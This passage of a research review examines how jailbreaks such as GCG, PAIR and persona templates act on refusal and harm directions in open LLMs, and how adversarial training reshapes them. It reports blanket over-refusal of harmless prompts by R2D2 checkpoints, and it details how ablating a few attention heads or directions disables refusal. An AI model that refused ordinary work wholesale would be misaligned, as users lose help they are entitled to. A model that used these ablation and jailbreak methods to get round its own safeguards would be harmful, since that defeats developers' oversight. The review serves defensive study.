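The refusal signal is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model, and some of these contributions could survive an attack that lowers the total. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such contributions from the attention heads of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They took a refusal direction from a middle layer, traced it back through the earlier layers, and scored how strongly each head's output contributed in that direction.

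The comparison covered scores on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful attacked versions of those same refused requests. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Successes were rare, so about 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

To compare two sets of scores, Yin and colleagues estimated a density for each and computed the overlap,

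OVL = ∫ min( p₁(x), p₂(x) ) dx,

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. They kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. In Llama 3 there were 118, out of 416 examined. Of these, 80 behaved much the same under attack, 21 pushed less towards refusal and 17 pushed more. In Llama 2, the numbers were 43, 20 and 19.

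More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. Each kind occupied similar layers in both models, which is more informative than the presence of both kinds, since any head that changes under attack must be either suppressed or strengthened. The 80 stable heads may be the best evidence that a harm signal survives, although the paper discusses the 17 strengthened heads more.

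To test what the suppressed heads do, Yin and colleagues then reduced their contribution to refusal on plain harmful requests. Llama 3 complied with 99.5% of the requests and Llama 2 with 83.7%, though both had refused nearly all of them before. When the same intervention was applied to an equal number of random heads, the compliance rates were 4.0% and 10.2%. Losing the contribution of a few early heads is therefore enough to disable refusal, but the researchers say that real attacks may disable it in other ways.

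The evidence for the strengthened heads is weaker. Successful attacks reduced average activation in the middle layers to 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activation by a further 18% in Llama 2 and 14% in Llama 3, so these heads supply a modest part of it. The experiment did not suppress random heads for comparison, and it measured activations rather than the models' answers.

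The strengthened heads may be detecting the attack template rather than harm in the request. Yin and colleagues also divided each head's score between the tokens of the original request and those of the attack template. The request tokens contributed little, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero for both suppressed and strengthened heads. The template tokens contributed about −1.5 standard deviations to the suppressed heads' scores and +1.5 to the strengthened heads' scores.

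The researchers conclude that the strengthened heads sustain the model's representation of harm. But these heads may respond mainly to the template, as a detector of attack artifacts would. Putting the pancake request in the same templates would test this.

Yin and colleagues also built a detector that averages the strongest scores from a much larger set of heads, without training the model. They evaluated it with Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Over ten datasets, the detector on Llama 3 8B averaged 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals and 0.880 for the safeguard model WildGuard. On Qwen 7B, the detector scored 0.860, compared with 0.506 for the model's refusals. On Llama 2 7B, the detector scored only 0.752.

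The activations clearly hold information that the refusals don't reflect, but some of it concerns how alarming a prompt sounds. On a hard subset of OR-Bench, the detector on Llama 3 passed only 41.8% of the harmless prompts, though this was still better than the model itself, which accepted 32.9%.

### Harm features that drive refusal features

Adding a harm signal through steering can cause a model to refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the harm signal a model computes itself has the same effect in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features.

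For each of seven categories of harmful request, Yeo and colleagues selected the 20 features that most affected refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the team took these to represent refusal. They took the remaining features, which were specific to some categories, to represent harmful concepts such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the shared features weakened refusal more than suppressing the specific ones, as this interpretation predicts.

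Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of 100 times as many features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot help", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. So in ordinary use the refusal signal depends partly on the harm signal. About half of the refusal activity remained, and it may come from other inputs or from harm features outside the 20 selected.

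Yeo and colleagues next examined disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. They had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to make the harm explicit again, and kept the pairs in which the model refused the explicit version. The table shows how much lower activity was for the disguised version than for the explicit one.

| Model and outcome | Fall in refusal features | Fall in harm features |
|---|---|---|
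| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

The Llama results fit the account in which the harm signal persists during a successful jailbreak but the refusal signal doesn't. In Gemma, successful jailbreaks halved the harm signal too. Most of that drop occurred at the final template tokens, so the harm features may have stayed more active over the request.

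GCG suffixes didn't work on either model, so the researchers used readable suffixes with framing words such as "fictional". These lowered refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama without changing the request. In one Gemma example, refusal features dropped sharply at the framing word, and also suppressing the harm features made little further difference. The framing word seems to interrupt the route by which harm features cause refusal.

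### Surviving harm or surviving words

All four papers derive their signals from plain harmful and harmless prompts, which differ in topic, vocabulary and sentence form as well as harm. Suffixes and persona templates usually keep the harmful request word for word. A direction that tracked dangerous words rather than harm would therefore stay high under those attacks, but fall when persuasion or PAIR changes the wording or when code breaks the words up. Zhao and Chua and their colleagues found a similar pattern, so the pattern by itself can't show that the direction tracks harm.

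Reading the signal at a single token adds a problem. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a template attack, the harmful request comes at the end, so the last instruction token is the same as in the plain request. The harm score could stay high partly for that reason. Chang and colleagues extracted a harm direction at this position in their one-billion-parameter models and checked how much of its variation the final token explained. They decided not to compare the refusal direction with this harm direction, and report that they do not know what the harm direction measures in four of their pretraining runs.

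Zhao and colleagues' best control uses the XSTest prompts that each model wrongly refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" for profit. The harm score correctly classified 100% of them as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. A score that only detected alarming words should have failed here. But the pool of harmless examples included XSTest prompts that the model had accepted, so the wrongly refused prompts may not have been entirely new to the harm score. Many of them are also questions, whereas AdvBench consists largely of commands, and sentence form was enough to cause errors in the probes that Wang and colleagues tested.

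Topic is harder to rule out. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction from hate and violence requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those from other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model label all the hate and violence requests harmless. Subtracting the political campaigning direction did so for 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction across categories did so for 52%. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category, until the researchers added examples from the same category. The harmfulness signal seems to be a group of related signals, each tied to a kind of danger.

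*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) controls for these differences more directly. It compared harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming words, using 120 prompts for each of the four combinations. In a logistic regression, harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming words by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). The refusal direction was also closer to a harm direction (cosine 0.34) than to one for alarming words (0.13). However, the harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest and Alpaca, so the coefficient for harm also includes differences between these datasets.

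*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) controls for topic by fitting its directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless JailbreakBench requests, paired by topic. It then tests the directions on WildJailbreak requests chosen to be far in meaning from the training requests. For a simple difference of means, subtracting within pairs gives the same result as subtracting the two overall averages, so the benefit comes from matching the topics.

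To reduce differences in vocabulary, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts with 161,430 disguised harmful prompts and repeatedly keeps the half that are hardest for a word-based classifier to tell from disguised harmless ones. This filtering would work well in a study of whether harm signals survive a jailbreak, because the harmless prompts are disguised too. If a harm direction still separated the two groups, neither individual words nor the presence of a disguise could easily explain the separation.

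An experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows why disguised harmless prompts are needed. They trained a probe on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it to successful jailbreaks. In Llama, the probe labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful, but a random control labelled 99% of them harmful. Because the test set also contained no harmless prompts, the probe's result is not strong evidence that the harm signal survives.

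Harm recognition is most doubtful for requests written in cipher. None of these experiments tests letter ciphers on their own, and CodeAttack, the nearest substitute, left almost no harm signal at the end of the prompt. The model may not have worked out the request by then, or it may represent the harm in a form that a direction fitted on plain English misses. The signal was moderate during the answer, which suggests that the model recognizes some of the harm late. To test this, researchers could have the model decode a message before answering, measure the harm signal after the decoding, and do the same with harmless messages in the same cipher.

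### Connecting the signal to refusal

Where the harm signal survives, adversarial training may only need to strengthen its connection to refusal, rather than teach the model to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that training can weaken this connection. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the models began to accept new harmful requests while their harm scores barely changed. This finding does not show whether similar training can strengthen the connection as easily.

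This possibility could also explain R2D2's uneven results. GCG suffixes leave the harm score high, so training against them could teach a model to refuse whenever that score is high. The model would then also resist human-written personas, which keep the request intact, but not rewordings that lower the score. Consistent with this, R2D2 resisted human jailbreaks far better than it resisted PAIR or TAP.

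A model repaired this way would have no suffix shortcut, but the harm signal it relies on would still fail under some disguises, so its recognition of harm would not be invariant. Failure against PAIR is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to detect jumbled text. R2D2 may also have learned to detect jumbled text, because it stopped answering HarmBench's contextual requests when they carried transferred suffixes, and a firmer link between refusal and an unchanged harm signal would not have that effect. Ablating the harm direction in R2D2 would help distinguish a firmer link from detection of jumbled text.

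## What adversarial training changes inside the model

No one seems to have published that ablation for R2D2. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. They reran R2D2 on Mistral 7B, saved checkpoints during training, and examined the model's answers and activations at the same checkpoints. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on ordinary conversations alone.

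### R2D2 from step to step

Both runs lasted 500 steps and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model. Lan and colleagues generated one set of GCG prompts using a single checkpoint and replayed it on every saved model. At three steps of the R2D2 run, they also ran adaptive attacks, generating new GCG and AutoDAN prompts for HarmBench's 400 requests.

| Measure | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
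|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2: ASR of the fixed GCG set | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| R2D2: ASR of adaptive GCG | 0% | not tested | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| R2D2: ASR of adaptive AutoDAN | 0% | not tested | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| R2D2: refusal of safe XSTest prompts | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| R2D2: refusal of 60 harmless tasks | 100% | not tested | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning: ASR of the fixed GCG set | 50.5% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
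| Ordinary fine-tuning: refusal of safe XSTest prompts | 6.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

At step 50 the model resisted every attack because it refused everything. It refused all of XSTest's safe prompts and all 60 tasks in a hand-scored audit, which included writing, reasoning and coding. Refusing everything requires neither harm recognition nor a suffix detector, so the model's ASR of zero is not evidence of either. By step 500 it answered most harmless prompts again, probably because the loss on ordinary conversations trained it to, and the attacks began to work.

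Replaying the fixed attack set missed much of the later weakness. At step 250, the fixed prompts succeeded 3.5% of the time, while GCG prompts made for that checkpoint succeeded 41.5% of the time. Someone who looked only at the fixed prompts and the falling over-refusal might have picked step 250 as a reasonable compromise.

The final model is also much less resistant to attack than the R2D2 that Mazeika and colleagues tested, against which GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time and AutoDAN 17.0%. In the new run, GCG succeeded more often than AutoDAN, even though the model was trained against GCG. The difference may come from the adapter or from the half weight that Lan and colleagues gave the away and toward losses. What they found inside their late checkpoints may therefore not hold for the original model.

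### Where the refusal direction goes

To track changes inside the model, Lan and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal at each checkpoint. A difference of means can separate harmful from safe prompts but still be a poor control if removing it disrupts the model's answers to all prompts, so they kept a direction only if ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts. They call the best direction that passes this test the admissible carrier.

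They measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's probability before the ablation and q its probability after. The limit was 0.10. If the model has two possible next tokens and an ablation shifts their probabilities from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the divergence is 0.08, which is within the limit. If the probabilities had started at 70% and 30%, the same final values would give a divergence of 0.18, which exceeds it.

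The candidates came from five token positions at the end of the prompt and from all but the last fifth of the layers. Each one that passed received the score

S = S_refuse + S_comply − KL.

For S_refuse, the researchers added the direction to safe prompts and took the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the harmful mean. For S_comply, they ablated the direction on harmful prompts and compared the result with the safe mean.

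Up to step 100, R2D2's best carrier was in layer 23 or 24 of 32, close to the last layer the search allowed. At steps 250 and 500, it was in layer 0, the first layer. The best carrier's score fell from about 1.9 to 1.1, mostly because S_refuse dropped from about 0.97 to 0.20.

Late-layer directions could still separate harmful from safe prompts at the later steps, but they had become less usable under the limit on disturbing safe prompts. The measurement therefore doesn't show that a mechanism moved from one end of the model to the other. The ordinary fine-tuned model had an early-layer carrier by step 50 and was easy to attack throughout, so an early carrier doesn't indicate robustness.

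Another weakness of the scores is that the published formulas measure how close the activations are to each mean after the intervention, without subtracting how close they were before. In a model that treats all prompts alike, the harmful and safe means point in nearly the same direction, so both cosines are close to 1 whichever direction the researchers add or remove. R2D2 behaved like such a model at steps 50 and 100. Its high early scores may be a by-product of blanket refusal, and the later drop may mean that the model had started to tell prompts apart again.

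Lan and colleagues also asked whether refusal had spread over more directions, which would make it harder to remove. They stacked the candidate directions and computed the effective rank,

exp( −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ ),

where qᵢ is the share of the total squared length that lies along component i. The rank is 1 if all the candidates line up, and 2 if they divide equally between two perpendicular components. A split of 95% to 5% gives 1.22. The measured values stayed near 1.24 in both runs, so refusal did not visibly spread. But the researchers stacked the directions at their natural lengths, and activations tend to grow through the layers, so the figure may mainly describe the later ones.

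Rotation doesn't explain the robustness either. By step 500, the leading three-dimensional subspace of candidates had rotated by up to 42.6° in the R2D2 model and up to 53.3° in the ordinary model, which was much easier to attack.

### Removing the direction increases refusals

When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in chat models, the models stopped refusing. In R2D2's later checkpoints, the opposite happened. Lan and colleagues removed either the carrier alone or the top three directions at the carrier's layer, and replayed the fixed attacks:

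| Removed | Step 250: ASR | Step 250: XSTest refusal | Step 500: ASR | Step 500: XSTest refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 66.4% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| The carrier | 0.3% | 76.4% | 0.3% | 36.4% |
| Three directions | 0% | 98.8% | 0% | 96.8% |

Removing three directions at step 500 also raised refusals in the audit of harmless tasks from 13.3% to 61.7%. The same kind of intervention had little effect on the ordinary model. Its ASR fell from 57.8% to 48.8%, and its XSTest refusals rose from 7.6% to 10.0%.

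Refusal may have become R2D2's default, with the model using early information about a prompt to decide when it can answer. Erasing that information would leave only the default. Another explanation, which the researchers don't discuss, is that removing directions from the first layer may garble the input for every later layer. R2D2 training has taught the model to refuse garbled input, and the ordinary model never had that training. Removing random directions of the same size from the same layer would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that refuses garbled input should refuse in that case too.

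Some of the drop in ASR may also come from reusing old prompts. A suffix found by search can stop working after a small change to the model, and Lan and colleagues didn't search for new suffixes after removing the directions.

At step 50, removing three directions cut XSTest refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer in the audit was then empty or nonsensical. Counting only refusals would have made the over-refusal look fixed.

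Lan and colleagues write that the carrier may mix harm, refusal and other influences on the model's policy, and they don't try to separate these. So the study gives good evidence that this R2D2 run passed through blanket refusal, but almost none about whether the model got better at recognising harm. It also covers only one base model and one seed, and its attacks included no human-written jailbreaks, ciphers or PAIR rewordings.

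### A more concentrated signal after latent training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one with further embedding-space training, and one with latent training with perturbations at layer 4. It pairs each of 100 harmful AdvBench requests with a harmless Alpaca instruction and computes the difference in their activations at layer 14.

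Abbas and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a set of vectors into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each one explains. In the original model, the first component explained 49% of the variation and the second 5%. After embedding-space training, the shares were 44% and 5%. After latent training, they were 54% and 20%, so two components explained about three-quarters of the variation. The researchers had expected the perturbations to disperse the refusal signal instead.

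Next they ablated each model's refusal direction at every layer and token, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. They also swapped directions between models. The table shows how often each model still refused:

| Direction ablated | Original | Embedding-space training | Latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model's | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
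| The latent-trained model's | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude from the first row that latent training made the model more vulnerable to its own direction and that the embedding-trained model was the most robust. But the models in that row were attacked with different directions. In each of the other two rows, every model was attacked with the same direction, and the latent-trained model refused most often. Latent training seems to have produced a more effective direction for attackers, and the latent-trained model resists that direction slightly better than the other models do.

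The 38.1% is also suspect. The embedding-trained model's own direction is the least effective of the three for attacking it, and the latent-trained model's direction lowers its refusal rate to 13.7%. Much of the embedding-trained model's apparent robustness comes from a poorly chosen attack. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

A more concentrated signal does not necessarily mean better recognition of harm. Suppose two harmful–harmless pairs give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). The first axis holds 18 of the total squared length of 50, or 36%. Now suppose training adds 6 to the first number for every harmful request. The differences become (9, 4) and (9, −4), and the first axis holds 162 of 194, or 84%. The signal is much more concentrated, but the model could be adding the 6 in response to AdvBench's phrasing, an alarming word or real harm,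 since AdvBench and Alpaca differ in all three.

Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations of harmful and harmless requests. Latent training appeared to make the two groups harder to separate, which is evidence against better recognition. They didn't test text jailbreaks or measure over-refusal, so the paper doesn't show how the concentration relates to the model's handling of disguised requests.

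Uniform refusals in the training data may be enough to produce a concentrated refusal signal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to the training loss on the first token of refusals. When refusals start the same way, their gradients point in the same direction and the signal stays low-dimensional. Training on varied openings spread the signal across more dimensions and made refusals harder to remove by ablation. A developer could therefore change how concentrated the signal is by editing the training refusals, without teaching the model anything about requests.

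Abbas and colleagues also ran the ablation one layer at a time. Layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models, so they found no sign of the shift to early layers that Lan and colleagues report. The two studies differed in training and in how they selected directions, and only Lan and colleagues excluded directions that disturbed safe prompts.

### Directions triggered by particular jailbreaks

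The clearest internal evidence for shortcuts comes from Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on jailbreaks and analysed how its activations changed, which excludes what the model could already do.

The training data held 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. Pan and colleagues took six known jailbreak methods, including PAIR, GCG and GPTFuzz, and a simple template of their own that presents a request as a question about the past. They applied these to between 0 and 160 requests from StrongREJECT and filled the rest of the harmful half with plain requests. They also included prompts from trigger removal, another attack of their own. The harmless prompts all came from OR-Bench, so they sounded alarming but were not disguised. The set of attacks was fixed, so this was a static method related to adversarial training.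 As with the 1,000 prompts in the earlier worked example, nothing in the data trained the model to distinguish a jailbreak's form from its harm.

The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The paper's main text says this taught the model to refuse, but its appendix says the target was a label, safe or unsafe. Some of the "refusals" below may therefore be labels. A second version used DPO with written refusals and helpful answers.

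Let x be an activation before fine-tuning and T(x) the activation after it. Pan and colleagues fitted the linear approximation

T(x) ≈ Wx + b

and applied singular value decomposition to W − I, where I is the identity matrix. If W equalled I, training would have added the same vector b to every activation. The components of W − I are the directions along which the change depends on the prompt.

They then traced each direction back to the words that activate it. In a sample jailbreak that combines a ChatGPT persona, a fictional study and a demand for a cheerful opening, four directions in layer 14 gave these results:

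| Direction | Words that activate it most | Relevance to the main refusal direction in layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| Second | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| Fifth | Pieces of "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| Sixth | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The first direction responds mainly to the harmful subject and contributes most to refusal. The fifth and sixth respond to traces of attack methods and also push towards refusal. The second responds to hypothetical framing and pushes away from refusal even after training.

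Pan and colleagues noticed that PAIR prompts often set an imaginary scene and tell the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help", so they removed the sixth direction while the model ran. The model lost the ability to refuse PAIR prompts but still refused the other attacks. General damage to the model can't easily explain this, since its perplexity on ordinary answers rose only from 6.59 to 7.32. Removing the main direction in layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in fine-tuning.

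This closely resembles the narrow repair in the three-number model, which learned to add to its refusal signal whenever the trace of a suffix was present. The fine-tuned Llama seems to have learned to do the same for PAIR's stock phrases. If so, it should also tend to refuse a pancake request that opens with "Imagine" and asks for a happy start. Pan and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in attack form, so the direction might instead respond only when such phrases accompany something harmful.

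The trigger-removal attack approaches the question from the other side. It finds the tokens that contribute most to a refusal, has a larger model rewrite the prompt without them, and repeats the process up to three times, with ten rewrites each time. The next table shows how often attacks got past the fine-tuned model, depending on how many examples of each attack the training set contained:

| Attack | 0 examples | 10 | 40 | 160 |
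|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewritten and nested in a scenario) | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 82% | 75% | 17% | 5% |
| Trigger removal | 77% | 78% | 52% | 30% |

Ten training examples stopped ReNeLLM completely but left PAIR almost as effective as before. A general improvement in recognising harm should have helped against both. The model more likely learned ReNeLLM's few fixed scenarios first and needed more examples for PAIR's varied prompts.

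Pan and colleagues take the continued success of trigger removal as a sign that safety training may pick up spurious correlations. That is plausible, but the test can't show which ones. The trigger tokens include framing words such as "hypothetical" and alarming words such as "divisive", so the attack could work because the model depends on either kind. Removing both may also soften the request. The attack has an advantage over ReNeLLM's templates because it selects rewrites by how the model responds.

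The pass rates also overstate the remaining danger. StrongREJECT scores how harmful answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for trigger removal fell from 0.677 to 0.031 after supervised fine-tuning on 160 examples, and to 0.213 with DPO. I would put more weight on the result from removing the sixth direction, because it links refusals of one attack family to that family's own phrases.

### Plots of disguised requests before and after training

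Two other groups plotted attacked requests before and after training. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests while subtracting parts of the refusal signal from the activations. The training used no jailbreak prompts, so all five attacks they plotted, including GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks, were new to the models.

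Before adversarial training, the attacked requests lay close to harmless ones in the activation space. After training, the two were easier to tell apart, which is consistent with better harm recognition. But harmless prompts that sound alarming also moved, from among the ordinary harmless prompts to a position between those and the harmful ones. Some of the separation may therefore come from a broader sensitivity to alarming-sounding prompts.

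The models' behaviour fits that reading. On Llama 3 8B, refusals of 130 harmless OR-Bench prompts rose from 10.0% to 52.3%. Yi and colleagues then applied a correction at run time that moves such prompts back towards the harmless region. The size of the rise is uncertain, because the paper gives two different figures for the corrected model, 26.2% and 36.2%. The plots also don't quantify how far each group moved, and they don't separate harm from refusal.

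Chua and colleagues use separate directions for harm and refusal, although their training is not adversarial. They train a model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions became much more similar in the trained layers, 25 to 28, and in the layers after them, while earlier layers barely changed. Successful DAN and PAIR prompts, which had activated at most one of the directions before training, moved into the same region as plain harmful requests.

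The method makes that move hard to interpret. Once the harm and refusal directions nearly coincide, a high projection on the harm direction may mean only that the model is about to refuse. Training also pushes harmless prompts away from both directions, but these prompts are plain, so the plots don't show where a harmless request in a DAN persona would land.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tracked a harmfulness direction through adversarial training and tested it on both held-out attacks and harmless requests written in the form of attacks. Zhao and colleagues list tracking their harmfulness direction through ordinary safety training as future work. Earlier studies have already used most of what this experiment needs.

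An experiment on adversarial training should start from one chat model with some safety training, so that there is already a harm direction to track. Researchers would train three copies for the same number of steps on the same harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The first copy would be trained to refuse the plain harmful requests, the second to refuse them with GCG suffixes searched during training, and the third to refuse them under embedding-space perturbations. The first copy would show what refusal training does without any attack. A fourth copy, trained to refuse every prompt with a suffix, including harmless ones, would show whether the measurements can detect a known suffix shortcut.

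The test set could have 200 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same sentence form. Each request would appear in six versions: plain, with random tokens, with a searched suffix, in a persona, in a PAIR-style rewording and in a letter cipher, for 2,400 prompts in total. WildJailbreak could supply material for the personas and fictional framings. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), it contains 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,710 disguised harmless ones. Researchers would still have to match these by topic and add the suffixes and ciphers.

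They would fit the harm and refusal directions on other plain pairs, at the two token positions Zhao and colleagues used. They would need to measure each trained copy twice, once with the starting model's directions and once with directions refitted on the copy. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses this comparison for refusal. If the old direction stops working and the new one works, the representation has rotated. If neither works, training has weakened the model's response to steering. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also distinguishes whether a direction still resembles the original from whether it still controls refusal.

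For each form f, the main quantity is the gap

G_f = (mean harm projection of harmful requests) − (mean harm projection of harmless requests),

divided by the same gap for plain requests. Suppose the plain means are 7 and 2, and the reworded means are 3 and 2. The reworded gap is 1, the plain gap is 5, and the ratio is 0.2. If training doubled the size of every activation, the reworded harmful mean would rise from 3 to 6, which could pass for better recognition, but the ratio would stay at 0.2. This precaution is worthwhile because Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew dramatically after circuit breaking.

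Researchers should also report the AUROC for each form. With 200 requests of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a rise to 0.9 would stand out clearly from noise.

The four explanations for a lower ASR on suffix attacks predict different results:

| What training taught | Harm gap in reworded requests | Refusal of harmless requests with random tokens | Refusal of plain harmless requests | Effect of ablating harm on refusals of suffixed harmful requests |
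|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant harm recognition | Rises | No change | No change | Most disappear |
| A firmer link from harm to refusal | No change | No change | No change | Most disappear |
| A suffix shortcut | No change | Rises | No change | Most remain |
| Blanket refusal | No change | Rises | Rises | Most remain |

Real models may show a mix of these patterns, so the sizes of the changes matter more than which row fits best. The ablation also needs a control that ablates random directions and a count of empty or nonsensical answers, given what happened to Lan and colleagues' model at step 50.

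Comparing the copies at a single checkpoint could produce any of these results, depending on when training stopped. A study should compare them at several training steps and at similar levels of over-refusal, ideally using models from more than one pretraining run. Lan and colleagues don't plan to release their checkpoints, so the study would have to train new ones. Their R2D2 run took about 187 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for ordinary fine-tuning, but most of the measurements need only single passes through the finished models.

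## Training methods that aim at invariance

Changes to training can partly substitute for that experiment. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals, but gives one copy an extra step meant to make its refusals independent of how a request is disguised. If that copy resists more unseen attacks than the other copy without refusing more harmless requests, ordinary training probably lacked what the extra step provides.

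### Refusing without the usual signal

ReFAT, short for Refusal Feature Adversarial Training, follows from the finding by Yu and colleagues that several kinds of attack lower the refusal component. During training, the method removes the refusal direction at every layer while the model reads a harmful request, and still requires a refusal. With x for a harmful request, r for a refusal, and x′ and y′ for an ordinary instruction and its answer, the loss is roughly

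L = −π · E[ log p(r | x, direction removed) ] − (1 − π) · E[ log p(r | x) ] − E[ log p(y′ | x′) ],

where π is the share of harmful examples that undergo the removal. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. No search is needed, which makes ReFAT cheap. By the researchers' count, it takes 1.5 forward passes where R2D2 takes 2,566.

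To justify the computational shortcut, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. Refusal directions from the last few layers were nearly the most damaging of the 100 vectors. This is a weak test, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions barely affects anything the model uses. A perturbation found by gradient descent would have been a stronger comparison.

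A model trained with ReFAT can also learn a shortcut. In the earlier three-number model, setting the first number of a plain harmful request to zero gives (0, 1, 1), while a pancake request is (2, 1, 1). The model could learn to refuse whenever the first number is close to zero, which never happens with ordinary text. It would then still accept the persona attack at (2, 5, 1). ReFAT models must therefore be tested on text attacks, and Yu and colleagues used four kinds that did not appear in training. They also attacked the models by setting the refusal component to its average for harmless requests.

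Their most useful baseline is plain refusal training, which uses the same data with π set to zero:

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal component reset | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
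| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

ReFAT cut PAIR's success by about half or more in every model, with no loss of XSTest compliance. Since the training data were the same, the removal step must have caused most of the difference. Learning to detect jumbled text can't explain the improvement, because ReFAT's training includes no suffixes and PAIR's prompts are readable. The model seems to have learned to base refusals on information that PAIR disturbs less than it disturbs the main refusal direction.

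R2D2 did much worse in the same comparison. On Mistral 7B, it lowered GCG's success rate to 22.7%, but PAIR still succeeded 39.5% of the time, hardly less than after plain refusal training. R2D2 was similarly uneven in HarmBench. On Llama 3 8B, it helped more against PAIR, lowering the attack's success rate to 19.4%.

Human-written jailbreaks are less informative because plain refusal training had already cut their success rate from 72.9% on the original Mistral to 15.3%. Many models that fail against personas may just need more examples of refusals.

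After ReFAT training, some GCG prompts still worked on Llama 3 by pushing the model to answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction misses harm in these settings because they compute it from standard English instructions, and they propose computing it from more varied text. ReFAT's protection is therefore not fully invariant to changes in language and register, even when the model can easily understand the text.

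The over-refusal figures are somewhat doubtful because the training data included 150 XSTest examples. The ASR results also lack independent confirmation. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

### Raising harm and refusal together

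HARC is meant to make harm recognition and refusal activate together, so that an attack can't suppress one and leave the other unused. Chua and colleagues train on activations at the two token positions discussed earlier, the end of the instruction and the end of the chat template. For a harmful request the loss is

max(0, m − cos(h_inst, v_harm)) + max(0, m − cos(h_post, v_refuse)),

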